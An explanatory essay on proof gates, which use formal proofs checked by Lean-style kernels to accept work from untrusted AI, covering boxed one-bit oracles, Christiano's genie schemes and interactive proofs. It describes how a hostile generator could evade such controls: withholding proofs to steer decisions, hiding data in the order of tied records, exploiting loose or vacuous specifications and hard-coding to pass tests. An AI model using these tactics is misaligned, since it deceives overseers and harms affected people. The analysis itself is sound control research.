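# Whether checking an AI's outputs with formal proofs makes its alignment irrelevant

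## What a proof gate is and why it might make motives irrelevant

A proof gate is a way to use an AI system's output without having to trust the system. The AI system (the generator) produces an output, such as a computer program, along with a formal proof that the output meets a specification. The specification is a requirement that someone wrote beforehand in a language precise enough for a machine. A much smaller program, the checker, then checks the proof. The output is released if the proof is valid and withheld if it isn't.

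Proof gates come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that hardware and software do what their designers intended. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about what a system is trying to do, and nobody has a dependable way to find that out. But a valid proof is valid no matter who wrote it. If the gate works, the generator's motives may not matter, and people could get reliable work out of a system they have no reason to trust.

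Proof gates also attract interest for a more everyday reason. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) cites reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generates 25–30% of their new code, and argues that people stop reviewing code carefully once it is good enough most of the time. Something other than a human reader then has to catch the bad code.

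### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Proofs in mathematics journals skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, and a referee decides whether the argument is convincing. A formal proof includes every step. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule from a short fixed list, so a computer can check the proof without understanding the subject.

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. Most recent AI work on formal proof uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that de Moura created in 2013. Mathematicians have taken it up partly because no researcher can personally verify every result their own work rests on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". They don't need to if Lean has checked the result. Lean users share Mathlib, a library of definitions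 and theorems that, according to de Moura, contains over 200,000 theorems.

Proof gates depend on formal proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while a checker for Metamath, another proof system, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An enormous AI system that nobody understands can therefore search for the proof, and a program short enough for one person to read in full can check it.

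Lean as a whole is far too big to read like that, but the part that checks proofs, called the kernel, is small. De Moura describes it as a few thousand lines of code. The rest of the system helps people or AI systems construct proofs, and includes tactics, which are small programs that fill in pieces of a proof automatically. None of it needs to be right, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a Peano Lab course text, summarizes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes." If a bug in a tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it, but a bug in the kernel itself might cause it to accept a proof of something false.

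One defence is to have more than one kernel. Carneiro (2024) wrote *Lean4Lean*, a second complete checker for the current version of Lean, in Lean itself. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib. Because Lean supports proofs about programs, he could also start proving that the checker is correct, and he reports proofs for parts of it.

The kernel depends on the compiler that turns its source code into machine instructions, and on the operating system and physical chip it runs on. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the checker's verdict to be reliable. The purpose of the design is to keep the generator outside the trusted base, but no design eliminates the trusted base entirely.

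### A sorting program goes through the gate

Suppose somebody needs a program that sorts lists of numbers, and wants an AI system to write it. The first job is the specification. Call the program *f*. Then *f* meets the specification if, for every list *x*:

1. the list *f*(*x*) is in order, and
2. *f*(*x*) contains exactly the items of *x*, each as many times as *x* does.

Both halves are necessary. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies only the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies only the second.

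The generator receives this specification and returns a program with a proof. The program might start with an empty list and insert the input's items one at a time, putting each in its proper place among those already there. The proof would first show that inserting an item this way into an ordered list gives an ordered list with the same items plus the new one. It would then proceed by induction. The empty list is in order, and each insertion preserves both halves of the specification, so both still hold after the last insertion. The proof takes a page or two and covers infinitely many inputs, of any length.

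The checker takes the program, the proof, and the specification as the person wrote it. If the generator could supply its own version of the specification, it could prove something else. The checker accepts the program if every step of the proof follows the rules and the last line is the required statement about this exact program. Otherwise, it rejects it. A good program with one bad step in its proof is therefore rejected too, which deprives the user of a useful program but lets nothing harmful through.

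Testing can rarely cover every input. There are about 3.6 million ways to arrange ten different numbers, and a tester could try them all, but for twenty numbers there are more than two billion billion. Any practical test suite therefore checks only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a generator that knows or guesses which ones can write a program that behaves well only on those. According to De Moura, a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in early 2026 hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. A proof about every input prevents this because it leaves no inputs unchecked.

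AI systems already do this with real software. De Moura describes an experiment in which his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude, a general-purpose AI system, convert the compression library zlib into Lean with minimal human guidance. The main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original data, at every compression level, for inputs under one gigabyte. The size limit was added only to make the proof easier to finish. De Moura concedes that zlib is much simpler than a database or a distributed system, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than that it can already handle more complex software.

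Lean's *Comparator* is a working gate, built for mathematics competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The organiser writes a trusted "Challenge" file containing the statement to prove, and the contestant sends a "Solution" file. Comparator handles every Solution the same way, whoever sent it. It processes the file inside a sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer), confirms that it proves the same statement as the Challenge and uses only permitted axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel.

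### Proof-carrying code

The arrangement is about thirty years old and wasn't designed with AI in mind. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to run other people's code inside its core, or kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Code runs fast there but can wreck the whole machine. They proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program is safe.

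The operating system first publishes a safety policy, a formal account of what a program may do. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the system keeps a table with an entry for each user, made up of a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read its own entry, may change the data only if the tag isn't zero, and may not access anything else. A fixed procedure works backwards through the program's instructions and builds one long logical formula. For each read from memory, it adds a clause stating that the address is readable, and for each write, a clause stating that the address is writable. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy, so the supplier has to prove the formula.

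Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, explains that the receiving side computes the formula from the code it received, which ties the proof to that code. If somebody alters the program in transit, the formula will usually change, and the old proof will no longer prove it. In the few cases where an altered program and proof still pass, Necula notes, the altered program still satisfies the safety policy.

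Necula contrasts proof-carrying code with the usual alternative, a cryptographic signature showing that the code comes from a trusted person. He considers signatures weak because even trusted people "can make errors occasionally or even act maliciously." With proof-carrying code, the receiver has to trust only the program that validates proofs and the soundness of its own policy.

The method worked on a small scale. Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters, short programs that select which network traffic an application gets to see, and the system validated each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further checks, and ran faster than the safe alternatives. The labour of producing proofs held the method back, and Necula and Lee named it as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Capable AI provers have changed this. But the policies were modest, and proving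 that a program touches only its own memory falls far short of proving that it does nothing we would regret.

### The argument in symbols

Let *y* be an output, *S* a specification and *p* a purported proof that *y* meets *S*. A checker is sound if the following holds:

> For every *p*, *y* and *S*, if the checker accepts *p* as a proof that *y* meets *S*, then *y* meets *S*.

The gate releases *y* only if the checker has accepted some *p*. Therefore every output that the gate releases meets *S*.

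The premise applies "for every *p*", which includes proofs written by an honest mathematician or a hostile superintelligence, and any string of symbols produced by a random process. The premise doesn't refer to the author of *p*, so no fact about the author can affect the conclusion. The value of a human reviewer's approval, by contrast, depends on whether the author was trying to deceive the reviewer and on which of the two is cleverer.

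Motives can still affect what the generator sends to the gate. A generator that dislikes its task can send rubbish or nothing, or choose among the many outputs that meet *S*. But if the checker is sound, the generator can't get an output released that fails *S*.

De Moura made the same point to human mathematicians in 2023, in slides for Lean: "It doesn't matter who you are." The point there was egalitarian, that an unknown amateur with a checked proof deserves the same hearing as a famous professor. Applied to AI, it means that an author people have good reason to distrust gets a hearing too.

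### Who makes the claim

Tegmark and Omohundro make the argument most directly, writing that people can validate safety proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the systems that generated them. No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. They therefore propose that AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", while humans control the specification, with AI assistance. They also imagine hardware that requires proofs, such as computer chips that only run programs with a proof of compliance and DNA synthesis machines that only operate with a proof of safety.

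They also argue that proof is the only adequate protection. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough adversary may find. This is a reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that anybody can find them at a practical length, and it doesn't cover properties that nobody has managed to write down formally.

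*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose coauthors include Tegmark and Omohundro, gives the idea a more careful framework with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a guarantee, ideally a formal proof, that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The framework is "agnostic" about how the AI inside was built, and the guarantee holds even if that AI remains a black box.

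The sorting program needs no world model, because its specification concerns only inputs and outputs. But most fears about AI concern its effects on the world. A proof that a chemical plant's controller never causes an explosion must include a model of the plant, and that model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this risk. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is about 37%, even though the proof is flawless. The motives of whoever wrote the proof are still irrelevant to its validity, but a valid proof is much less reassuring here than it was for sorting.

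Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), who are working engineers, make a narrower version of the claim in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and had AI systems prove some of the required theorems. Since the Lean kernel checks every proof, they write, "AI output cannot compromise soundness." That is right in the sense they intend, because a correct kernel won't accept a false theorem, however wrong or devious the AI prover is. But their theorems are about the Lean translation, so the translator must be trusted too. One of the two translation tools they used has known mismatches with Rust on certain patterns of code, and they had to keep to a fragment of the language where they consider it reliable. Their sample is also tiny, with only two theorems that an AI prover proved on its own, and human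 engineers still designed the specifications.

### Motives, mistakes and sabotage

Tegmark and Omohundro use "alignment" mostly for the training methods that push a neural network's behaviour towards human preferences. Here it means something closer to motive, so a generator is aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. Alignment in this sense is separate from ability, and a misaligned generator can still be very good at its job.

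Suppose two generators each write a faulty sorting program. The first is trying to do the job but makes a mistake, and its program drops repeated items, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The second is trying to cause trouble, and its program sorts every list correctly unless the list contains one particular eleven-digit number, in which case it silently deletes an entry. Ordinary tests will probably catch the first fault but almost certainly miss the second. The gate stops both because each program breaks the second half of the specification on some input, so neither has a valid proof.

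This is an advantage over testing, and not just for small examples. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that tests have trouble ruling out a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends. A proof that covers all inputs also applies to those the system receives outside the test.

The difference between error and sabotage matters again if the gate itself has a weakness. If the checker wrongly accepts one very odd kind of proof, a generator making honest mistakes might submit millions of proofs without ever producing that kind, but a generator looking for the flaw has to find it only once. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and recommends stricter checks for the malicious ones. It counts unreviewed AI-generated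 proofs as malicious. This is a precaution, not a finding about any AI system, but it's the right precaution for anyone who claims that motives don't matter.

### The four conditions

The formal argument shows only that *y* meets *S*. The generator's motives are irrelevant only if four other conditions all hold, even against a generator that is searching for exceptions. Where one of them fails, people still need some confidence in the generator's motives, which is called residual trust.

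1. *The checker is sound and runs as written.* Soundness is a property of a mathematical function, while the checker in use is software on a machine. The function might have a flaw, as Lean's kernel did until a fix in July 2026 that The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records, or the software might not compute the function faithfully.

2. *The specification covers everything that matters.* The proof constrains the output exactly as far as *S* does, and the sorting specification, for one, has no clause about running time. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees the bright side: the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long but the statement is short, so a human has to check only that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. He adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all. For Dalrymple and colleagues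 the condition extends to the world model, which should include every future effect that bears on the specification.

3. *Nothing gets out except through the gate.* Any way for the generator to affect the world that the checked proof doesn't constrain is an ungated channel. A note to the user that accompanies the program is one. The proof file can be another, because Lean tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the computer that runs them, which is why Comparator opens submissions in a sandbox.

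4. *People rely only on what was proved.* Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend proof-carrying code to the answers of AI systems, with tax computation as one of their cases. They state plainly that the authenticity of the inputs is out of scope. The proof establishes that the tax bill follows from the documents under the published rules. Somebody who reads "verified" on the bill and concludes that the amount is correct has also assumed that the documents are genuine, and no checker looked at that.

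## The strictest gate: one theorem chosen in advance and one bit out

A hostile generator can do less with a gate that releases less information. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes a gate that releases a single bit, a 1 or a 0. The title refers to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual list of axioms for mathematics. The piece is a short dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote with others for Arbital, a website about AI alignment. In it, Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI system, and Bob keeps finding ways around them.

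### How Alice and Bob get down to one bit

Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions, usually called an oracle. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well she can make answering questions its only goal. If she gets this wrong, it may have other goals.

So Alice tries confining the AI to a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for sending answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on currents in the computer's transistors, and that people can't list everything a far more intelligent system might do with those currents. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the human who reads its answers. Alice won't tell it that humans exist, but Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code.

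Alice then cuts the answer to a few bits. Bob objects that the AI can also send information by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the time of the answer. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) describes a similar gate with a simple timing rule. The gate accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always reports the result at exactly ten minutes.

A few bits can still do harm if people act on them. Alice wants to ask an AI which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob answers that a hostile system could pick the policy that helps a future hostile AI, and nobody could check its answer. Alice doubts that the system could coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet, but Bob is sure it could.

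Her last proposal is that humans choose a theorem in advance and the AI sends a proof to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Nobody reads the proof. Bob grants that this "might actually work" but immediately adds that it's useless.

Alice's earlier restrictions only shortened the AI's message. The last one also lets her check one of the two possible answers. An AI asked to compare two policies can give either answer regardless of the truth, but when it's asked for a proof, a sound verifier outputs 1 only if the theorem has a proof.

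All of this assumes that nothing but the bit gets out. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposes running the AI under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The operators would decrypt the verdict first, and see the output only if the verdict is a pass. Unless the AI can break the encryption, nobody outside could tell its computations from those of a harmless program. Christiano concedes that the decryption key might leak through radiation from the machine that uses it. Homomorphic encryption also slows computation, by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 according to *FHE can't save us* (2024).

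### Why a 1 means something and a 0 doesn't

If a sound verifier outputs 1 for the chosen theorem *T*, then ZF proves *T*. Anyone who accepts ZF's axioms should then accept *T*, whether or not the generator is aligned.

A 0 has at least four possible explanations:

- *T* is false.
- *T* is true, but ZF can't prove it.
- *T* has a proof, but the generator didn't find it in time.
- The generator found a proof and kept it back.

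Even when the author is honest, a flawed proof leaves the reader unconvinced of a statement that may still be true, as Katz (2005) observes in *Notes on Complexity Theory*. The fourth explanation is that a hostile author withheld the proof, and nobody outside the box can tell this from the other three. Asking for a proof that *T* is false doesn't solve the problem, because the generator can withhold that proof too.

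An oracle that reported a proof whenever one existed would be far more informative than Alice's box. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* gives the example of asking whether a computer program ever stops. If the program does stop, there is a proof of that, however long, so a "no" from the oracle would establish that the program runs forever, which a 0 from Alice's box would not.

The generator can also gain some influence by withholding proofs. Suppose people ask it to prove 20 theorems, and it can prove all of them. By choosing which proofs to submit, it can produce any of 2^20 (about a million) patterns of 1s and 0s, and every 1 will be correct. Or suppose a company has two designs for a power station's controller, asks for a safety proof of each, and plans to build whichever design gets one. If both proofs exist, the generator can decide which controller the company builds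 by submitting only one of them, without getting anything false past the verifier. So the generator's motives still affect which truths people learn and what they do as a result.

### Getting a whole proof out, one bit at a time

People usually want the proof itself, not just confirmation that it exists. Christiano imagines a genie that hates humanity, kept in a bottle with a filter on everything it says. Letting through any valid proof would be reckless, because a valid proof can also contain an encoded threat or a trick to gain the genie more influence. He therefore has the filter report only whether the proof is valid, and asks many questions.

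Christiano first asks for a proof of length 1, then one of length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. He then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the verdict is no, he tries 1, and he continues digit by digit until he has the whole proof. The result should be the shortest proof the genies could find and, among those of equal length, the first in dictionary order. This takes about two questions per bit, but he also sketches a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

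The procedure is meant to leave only one acceptable answer, so that the genie can't choose among correct ones. A commenter on the post, jimrandomh, describes the danger of such a choice as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you."

But this only works if the genies never withhold a proof. Suppose the theorem has exactly two shortest proofs, 0110 and 1011, and the genies want the second released because of something hidden in it. Christiano asks for a proof beginning with 0. The genie submits nothing, so the filter outputs "no". That single false answer is enough to make the remaining questions produce 1011.

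Christiano's defence was to summon a new genie for each question, free it if it succeeded, and destroy it if it failed. He assumed that each genie would care more about being freed than about anything else. This is much weaker than assuming the genie is benevolent, but it is still an assumption about motives, and somebody would have to build an AI for which it is true. Yudkowsky replied that the genies might cooperate without contact, each predicting what others in the same position would do. Christiano resisted this at first but later added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

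### Proofs by conversation

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) returns to the problem with better mathematics. It starts from NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. One such question is whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols, where the proof is the certificate. The post calls a boxed AI an NP-oracle if its certificates go to a checker that releases only the verdict. Alice's box is one example, and it has the weakness that Christiano ran into, which is that the AI can prove a "yes", but a "no" might just be a refusal.

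Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined in 1985 (IISc, *Lecture 22*, 2014), can fix part of this. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that has modest computing power. The exchange helps the verifier only if its questions are random. Rao (2023) explains in *Permanent and Interactive Proofs* that if the questions are predictable, the prover can write out the whole conversation beforehand and submit it as an ordinary certificate.

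The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Four points in a row, joined by three lines, are not isomorphic to one point joined to three others, because only the second graph has a point where three lines meet. With thousands of points, it can be much harder to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic. A prover can show that they are by giving the relabelling, but nobody knows how to give a short written proof for every pair that isn't isomorphic.

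A conversation works, though. Call the graphs *G*₁ and *G*₂. In each round:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose *G*₁ or *G*₂.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, *H*, to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph that *H* came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover gets it wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, *H* is isomorphic to only one of them, and a capable prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, every possible *H* is exactly as likely to come from *G*₁ as from *G*₂. *H* then contains no information about the coin, so a lying prover can only guess, even if it is superintelligent. It passes each round with probability 1/2, so it passes 20 independent rounds with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

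A one-in-a-million chance of error isn't reassuring if the generator can make millions of attempts, but extra rounds lower the chance and take little work. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 25*, a suspicious professor questions his students 100 times, which cuts a liar's chance of fooling him to less than one in 10^30. The chance never reaches zero, and Svensson (2018), in *Computational Complexity*, notes that demanding zero error would shrink the class of provable statements back to NP. An interactive proof therefore gives a slightly weaker guarantee than an ordinary formal proof, even when everything works.

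The protocol also adds a source of randomness to the trusted base, and even a very capable AI must be unable to predict it. A prover that could see or predict the coin flips would pass every round whether or not the graphs were isomorphic. Interactive proofs don't need secret coins in general, since Svensson gives a theorem by Goldwasser and Sipser that any protocol with secret coins has a counterpart with public ones and at most two more rounds. But the verifier still reveals the public coins message by message, and the prover mustn't know them early.

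Beyond graph problems, interactive proofs cover every question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE). That includes perfect play in many generalized board games and, more relevant here, the "no" answers to NP questions. The post calls a boxed AI that proves its answers this way an IP-oracle.

This closes the gap in Christiano's procedure. To steer the questioner from 0110 to 1011, the generator now has to convince the verifier that no proof begins with 0. That is false, so the generator will almost certainly fail. It can refuse to take part, but then the questioner gets neither a yes nor a no and doesn't move on to 1. The box therefore releases either the one answer the question determined or nothing.

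It is much less clear whether any AI could play the prover. The post admits that nobody should expect an AI to solve every PSPACE problem, and it leaves open how much extra work the protocol demands. Christiano had run into a related difficulty in the comments on his own post. He thought a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann Hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could prove they had found the shortest proof. Extracting the shortest proof from an IP-oracle requires that kind of knowledge.

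The AI could also refuse to answer some questions in order to steer people towards others, and so towards a plan of its own. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this "a potentially fatal obstacle". The post suggests running several AIs on problems of different difficulty and dropping any that seem to be holding back, but this requires knowing how hard the problems are. It also suggests deciding in advance which question will follow each possible response. This stops people from improvising under the AI's influence, but they must then devise a good plan without its help.

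### Is one bit any use?

Bob objects that proving known theorems won't save the world. Alice suggests asking whether ZF proves the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. She says the box could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob doesn't deny this, but he says that people at MIRI, a research institute working on AI alignment, hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want. He says that if they had owned the box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would have gained perhaps a month.

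Bob's standard is unusually demanding. He wants a pivotal act, something that would stop other people's AI systems from destroying the world, and most valuable inventions wouldn't do that. But his point about theorems also applies to more ordinary work, because people using a box that only proves statements still have to find the right statements to prove.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* tries to meet Bob's standard. It lists proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, and finding security holes as clearly possible, though probably not pivotal. Designing nanotechnology would be pivotal, but only if somebody can specify the devices mathematically, which the post leaves as an open question. The main obstacle, according to the post, is that the questions people care about lack mathematical definitions.

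A commenter objected that a 1 would only show that a nanotechnology design exists, while finding it might remain extremely hard. The post also described asking the box for designs, which didn't sound like a one-bit system. The author replied that the commenter was describing the NP-oracle, and that an IP-oracle can yield a complete design through a series of yes-or-no questions. That answer is good in principle, but it relies on the AI being able to prove the "no" answers too, and the specification is still as hard to write as before.

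The most valuable request would be for a provably benevolent AI, which Christiano had in mind in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people could verify such an AI from a hostile designer before they could build one themselves. He envisioned proofs that would preserve programmers' good intentions as their AI modified itself, and he expected checking an enemy's finished AI to take much stronger methods.

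### Letting the AI suggest the theorem

Since finding theorems is the hard part, Alice finally proposes that the AI suggest some. It might, for example, outline a new kind of AI and prove something about it. Bob is now very worried, because the proof could be valid while the outline hides a trick that lets the AI take control later. Researchers would study the outline and build on it, so the AI would be shaping future AI systems through a channel that Alice had spent the whole conversation trying to close.

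If *M* different outputs would pass the gate, a generator that chooses among them can send up to log₂ *M* bits to whoever receives the result. If only one output can pass, the choice of output carries zero bits, and the generator can only choose whether to answer. A page of 3,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits. The generator could send fewer than that, because not every string of characters is a provable theorem, but still far more than one bit.

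People can therefore get more from a gate by giving the generator more to decide:

| What the gate releases | What the generator decides | What people gain |
|---|---|---|
| One bit about a theorem that people chose | Whether to submit a proof | Knowledge that the theorem is true |
| The only acceptable answer, extracted by interactive proofs | Whether to answer | A complete proof or design, if the AI can carry out the protocol |
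| Any valid proof or program | Which valid one to send | A usable result at much lower cost |
| A theorem of the AI's choosing, with its proof | The subject as well | New ideas |

Arbital concludes that concrete plans for a restricted AI often turn out to be either not very safe or not very useful. The tradeoff between safety and usefulness varies by task, however. If engineers have already written a program and its specification, they lack only a proof that the program is correct, and a single bit can tell them that one exists. The generator then supplies no code or text, so it can refuse to help but can't put anything into the program.

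## What the specification leaves the generator free to choose

Most people who use a proof gate will want a program or a design from it, which a single bit can't provide. Once the gate releases something that complicated, nearly everything depends on the specification. The checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what its writer wanted, because the only way to give a checker the writer's intentions is to write another formal statement. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a course lecture from 2026, calls this the "faithfulness gap".

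### Theorems that are true for the wrong reason

The lecture includes a Lean theorem named "primes_are_odd" that covers only prime numbers equal to 4. No such primes exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean accepts the proof. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. A reader who saw only the name would probably take it for the familiar fact that every prime number above 2 is odd.

A reader can spot an impossible assumption in a one-line theorem, but a real specification may draw on dozens of definitions, and two of them may combine to create one. The lecture's main case study is a project that formalized a paper about building every function on a scientific calculator from one operation. Some of the project's corollaries depend on an assumption, and it gives no example that satisfies it. The project acknowledges that these corollaries may not apply to anything.

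Definitions can cause subtler problems. Mathlib gives its functions on the real numbers a value everywhere, so it defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose the specification for a hospital drug pump requires that the volume of each dose, divided by its duration, never exceeds 5 millilitres per minute. A control program that schedules the whole syringe as a dose of duration zero has a rate of zero, so it provably meets the requirement. A specification can also easily require only that the program's answer is correct if the program finishes, which a program that runs forever satisfies for any task.

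One precaution is to also ask for a proof that at least one realistic case satisfies the assumptions. That would expose the theorem about primes equal to 4. It wouldn't help with the drug pump, because many ordinary doses satisfy the assumptions and the specification treats them correctly. A better check for the pump is to list some unacceptable outputs and confirm that the specification excludes them, though this only finds flaws that somebody thought to look for.

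### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib is that decompression recovers the original data. This would also hold for a program that copies its input unchanged in both directions and saves no space. Everyone involved knew that compression should make files smaller, but the theorem doesn't include that requirement.

It is hard to add a requirement that the compressor make files smaller. No program can shrink every file and still recover it, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so two long files would end up with the same compressed version. A better specification would have to describe which files should shrink and by how much, and nobody has a neat definition of the files that people usually compress. The theorem also covers only data that went through the compressor first, so it doesn't establish what the decompressor does with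 a damaged file or one that an attacker made.

Some requirements are hard to state. A user might want a program that never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's server. The specification would have to describe all those servers, including faults their owners haven't found. A rule that the program never contacts another computer would be far easier to specify, but the program then couldn't do a task that needs the internet.

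### Proofs about a different program

To prove something about a program in Python or C, people usually need a version of it in the proof assistant's own language. If the generator writes that version, it may simplify the program. For example, when asked to verify a complicated, buggy sorting routine, it might write a simpler routine, prove that one correct and report success. The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to the buggy routine, which is still in use.

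Running the original software and its Lean translation on many inputs and comparing the results catches careless translations. But a hostile generator could make its translation differ from the original only on a very rare input, which the tests would probably miss. Writing the software in Lean from the start avoids the translation, although people must still trust the compiler, and most existing software isn't in Lean.

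A translation can also describe the program correctly but the machine incorrectly. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, warns against treating a computer's floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, as if they were real numbers. For every real number *x*, *x* + 1 is greater than *x*, but in the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 gives 10^16 again. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof that a program never alters another program's memory therefore assumes that reading memory on that chip doesn't change what is stored nearby.

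People can extend the formal model to include the compiler, the chip and, for a nuclear plant, the temperature of the reactor. But somebody has to compare each addition with reality. Eventually, reviewing the specification becomes as hard as reviewing the program would have been.

### A thousand correct answers

Even an error-free specification usually permits more than one output. As calculated earlier, a generator that chooses among *N* permitted outputs controls log₂ *N* bits.

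Sorting numbers leaves no freedom in the output, because equal numbers are interchangeable and a list of numbers has only one sorted order. Suppose instead that a hospital wants to sort appointment records by date, and each record holds a patient's name, a date and a test result. When two patients have the same date, either can come first, and both orders satisfy the specification. With ten such pairs and no other ties, there are 2^10 = 1,024 correct orderings. The program has to pick one, so whoever wrote it controls 10 bits of the output in each such run. If all twenty patients have the same date, there are 20! correct orderings, which is about 61 bits.

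The freedom to choose the order of ties can be used to leak private data. Suppose the hospital posts the sorted list in the waiting room, showing only names and dates. A hostile generator could write a program that lists patients with the same date alphabetically, except that it puts those who tested positive ahead of those who tested negative. Whenever two tied names are out of alphabetical order, anyone who knows the trick can conclude that the first patient tested positive and the second negative. The list is still in order by date and contains exactly the right records, so the program has a valid proof.

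The hospital can prevent this by adding one requirement:

> For every date, the records with that date appear in the output in the same order as in the input.

Programmers call this a stable sort. Only one list now satisfies the specification for each input, so the specification fully determines the order. The requirement is easy to meet, since the insertion method from the earlier sorting example meets it if each new record goes after any that it ties with. But whoever writes the specification has to think of it, and someone picturing a list of numbers would have no reason to.

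A different requirement would protect the patients without fixing the order: if two inputs differ only in their test results, the program must list the same names in the same order for both. The program could still favour some patients over others by name, but it couldn't reveal anyone's result through the order. The hospital could also leave the specification unchanged and shuffle the tied records afterwards with its own small program. Both remedies again depend on somebody noticing that ties matter.

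For many tasks, nobody can reduce the generator's choice to one output. If a school asks for a timetable without clashes, the generator may have millions to choose from. The school could ask for the best timetable by some measure, with a rule for breaking ties, but then the generator would have to prove that no other timetable is better, which is usually much harder than proving that a timetable has no clashes. Even the specification of a stable sort fixes only what the program returns. Many programs return the same lists, and the choice among them matters if people read the code or care how long it takes to run.

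The number of bits measures how much the generator decides, not how much those decisions matter. A generator might settle thousands of bits by naming variables in a program that nobody reads. In the earlier power station example, a single bit determined which controller the company built. A loose specification can also be good. The safety policy for Necula and Lee's packet filters permitted an enormous number of programs, including useless ones, but none could write to memory that the policy put off limits. If the user would accept every permitted output, it doesn't matter which one the generator prefers.

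### One specification, two generators

An honest generator treats the specification as a partial description of what the user wants and tries to work out the rest. Given the hospital's first specification, it would probably keep tied records in their original order, because people often expect that. It might guess wrong, but not on purpose. A hostile generator treats anything the specification doesn't forbid as allowed.

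Suppose 1,024 outputs satisfy a specification and one of them would do serious harm. A generator that picked at random would choose the harmful output about 0.1% of the time. An honest generator should choose it less often, because it will avoid the harmful output if it recognizes it. A hostile generator that can find the harmful output will choose it every time.

In symbols, let *h*(*y*) be the harm that an output *y* would do. With a hostile generator, the user has to be able to accept

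> the maximum of *h*(*y*) over every *y* that satisfies the specification.

With an honest generator, the user only risks harm from the outputs it is likely to choose, which may be a small and harmless part of the set that meets the specification. So the same specification can be adequate for an honest generator and dangerously loose for a hostile one, even though the checker is sound and every proof is valid. If people add a clause that rules out the worst output, the hostile generator chooses the next worst.

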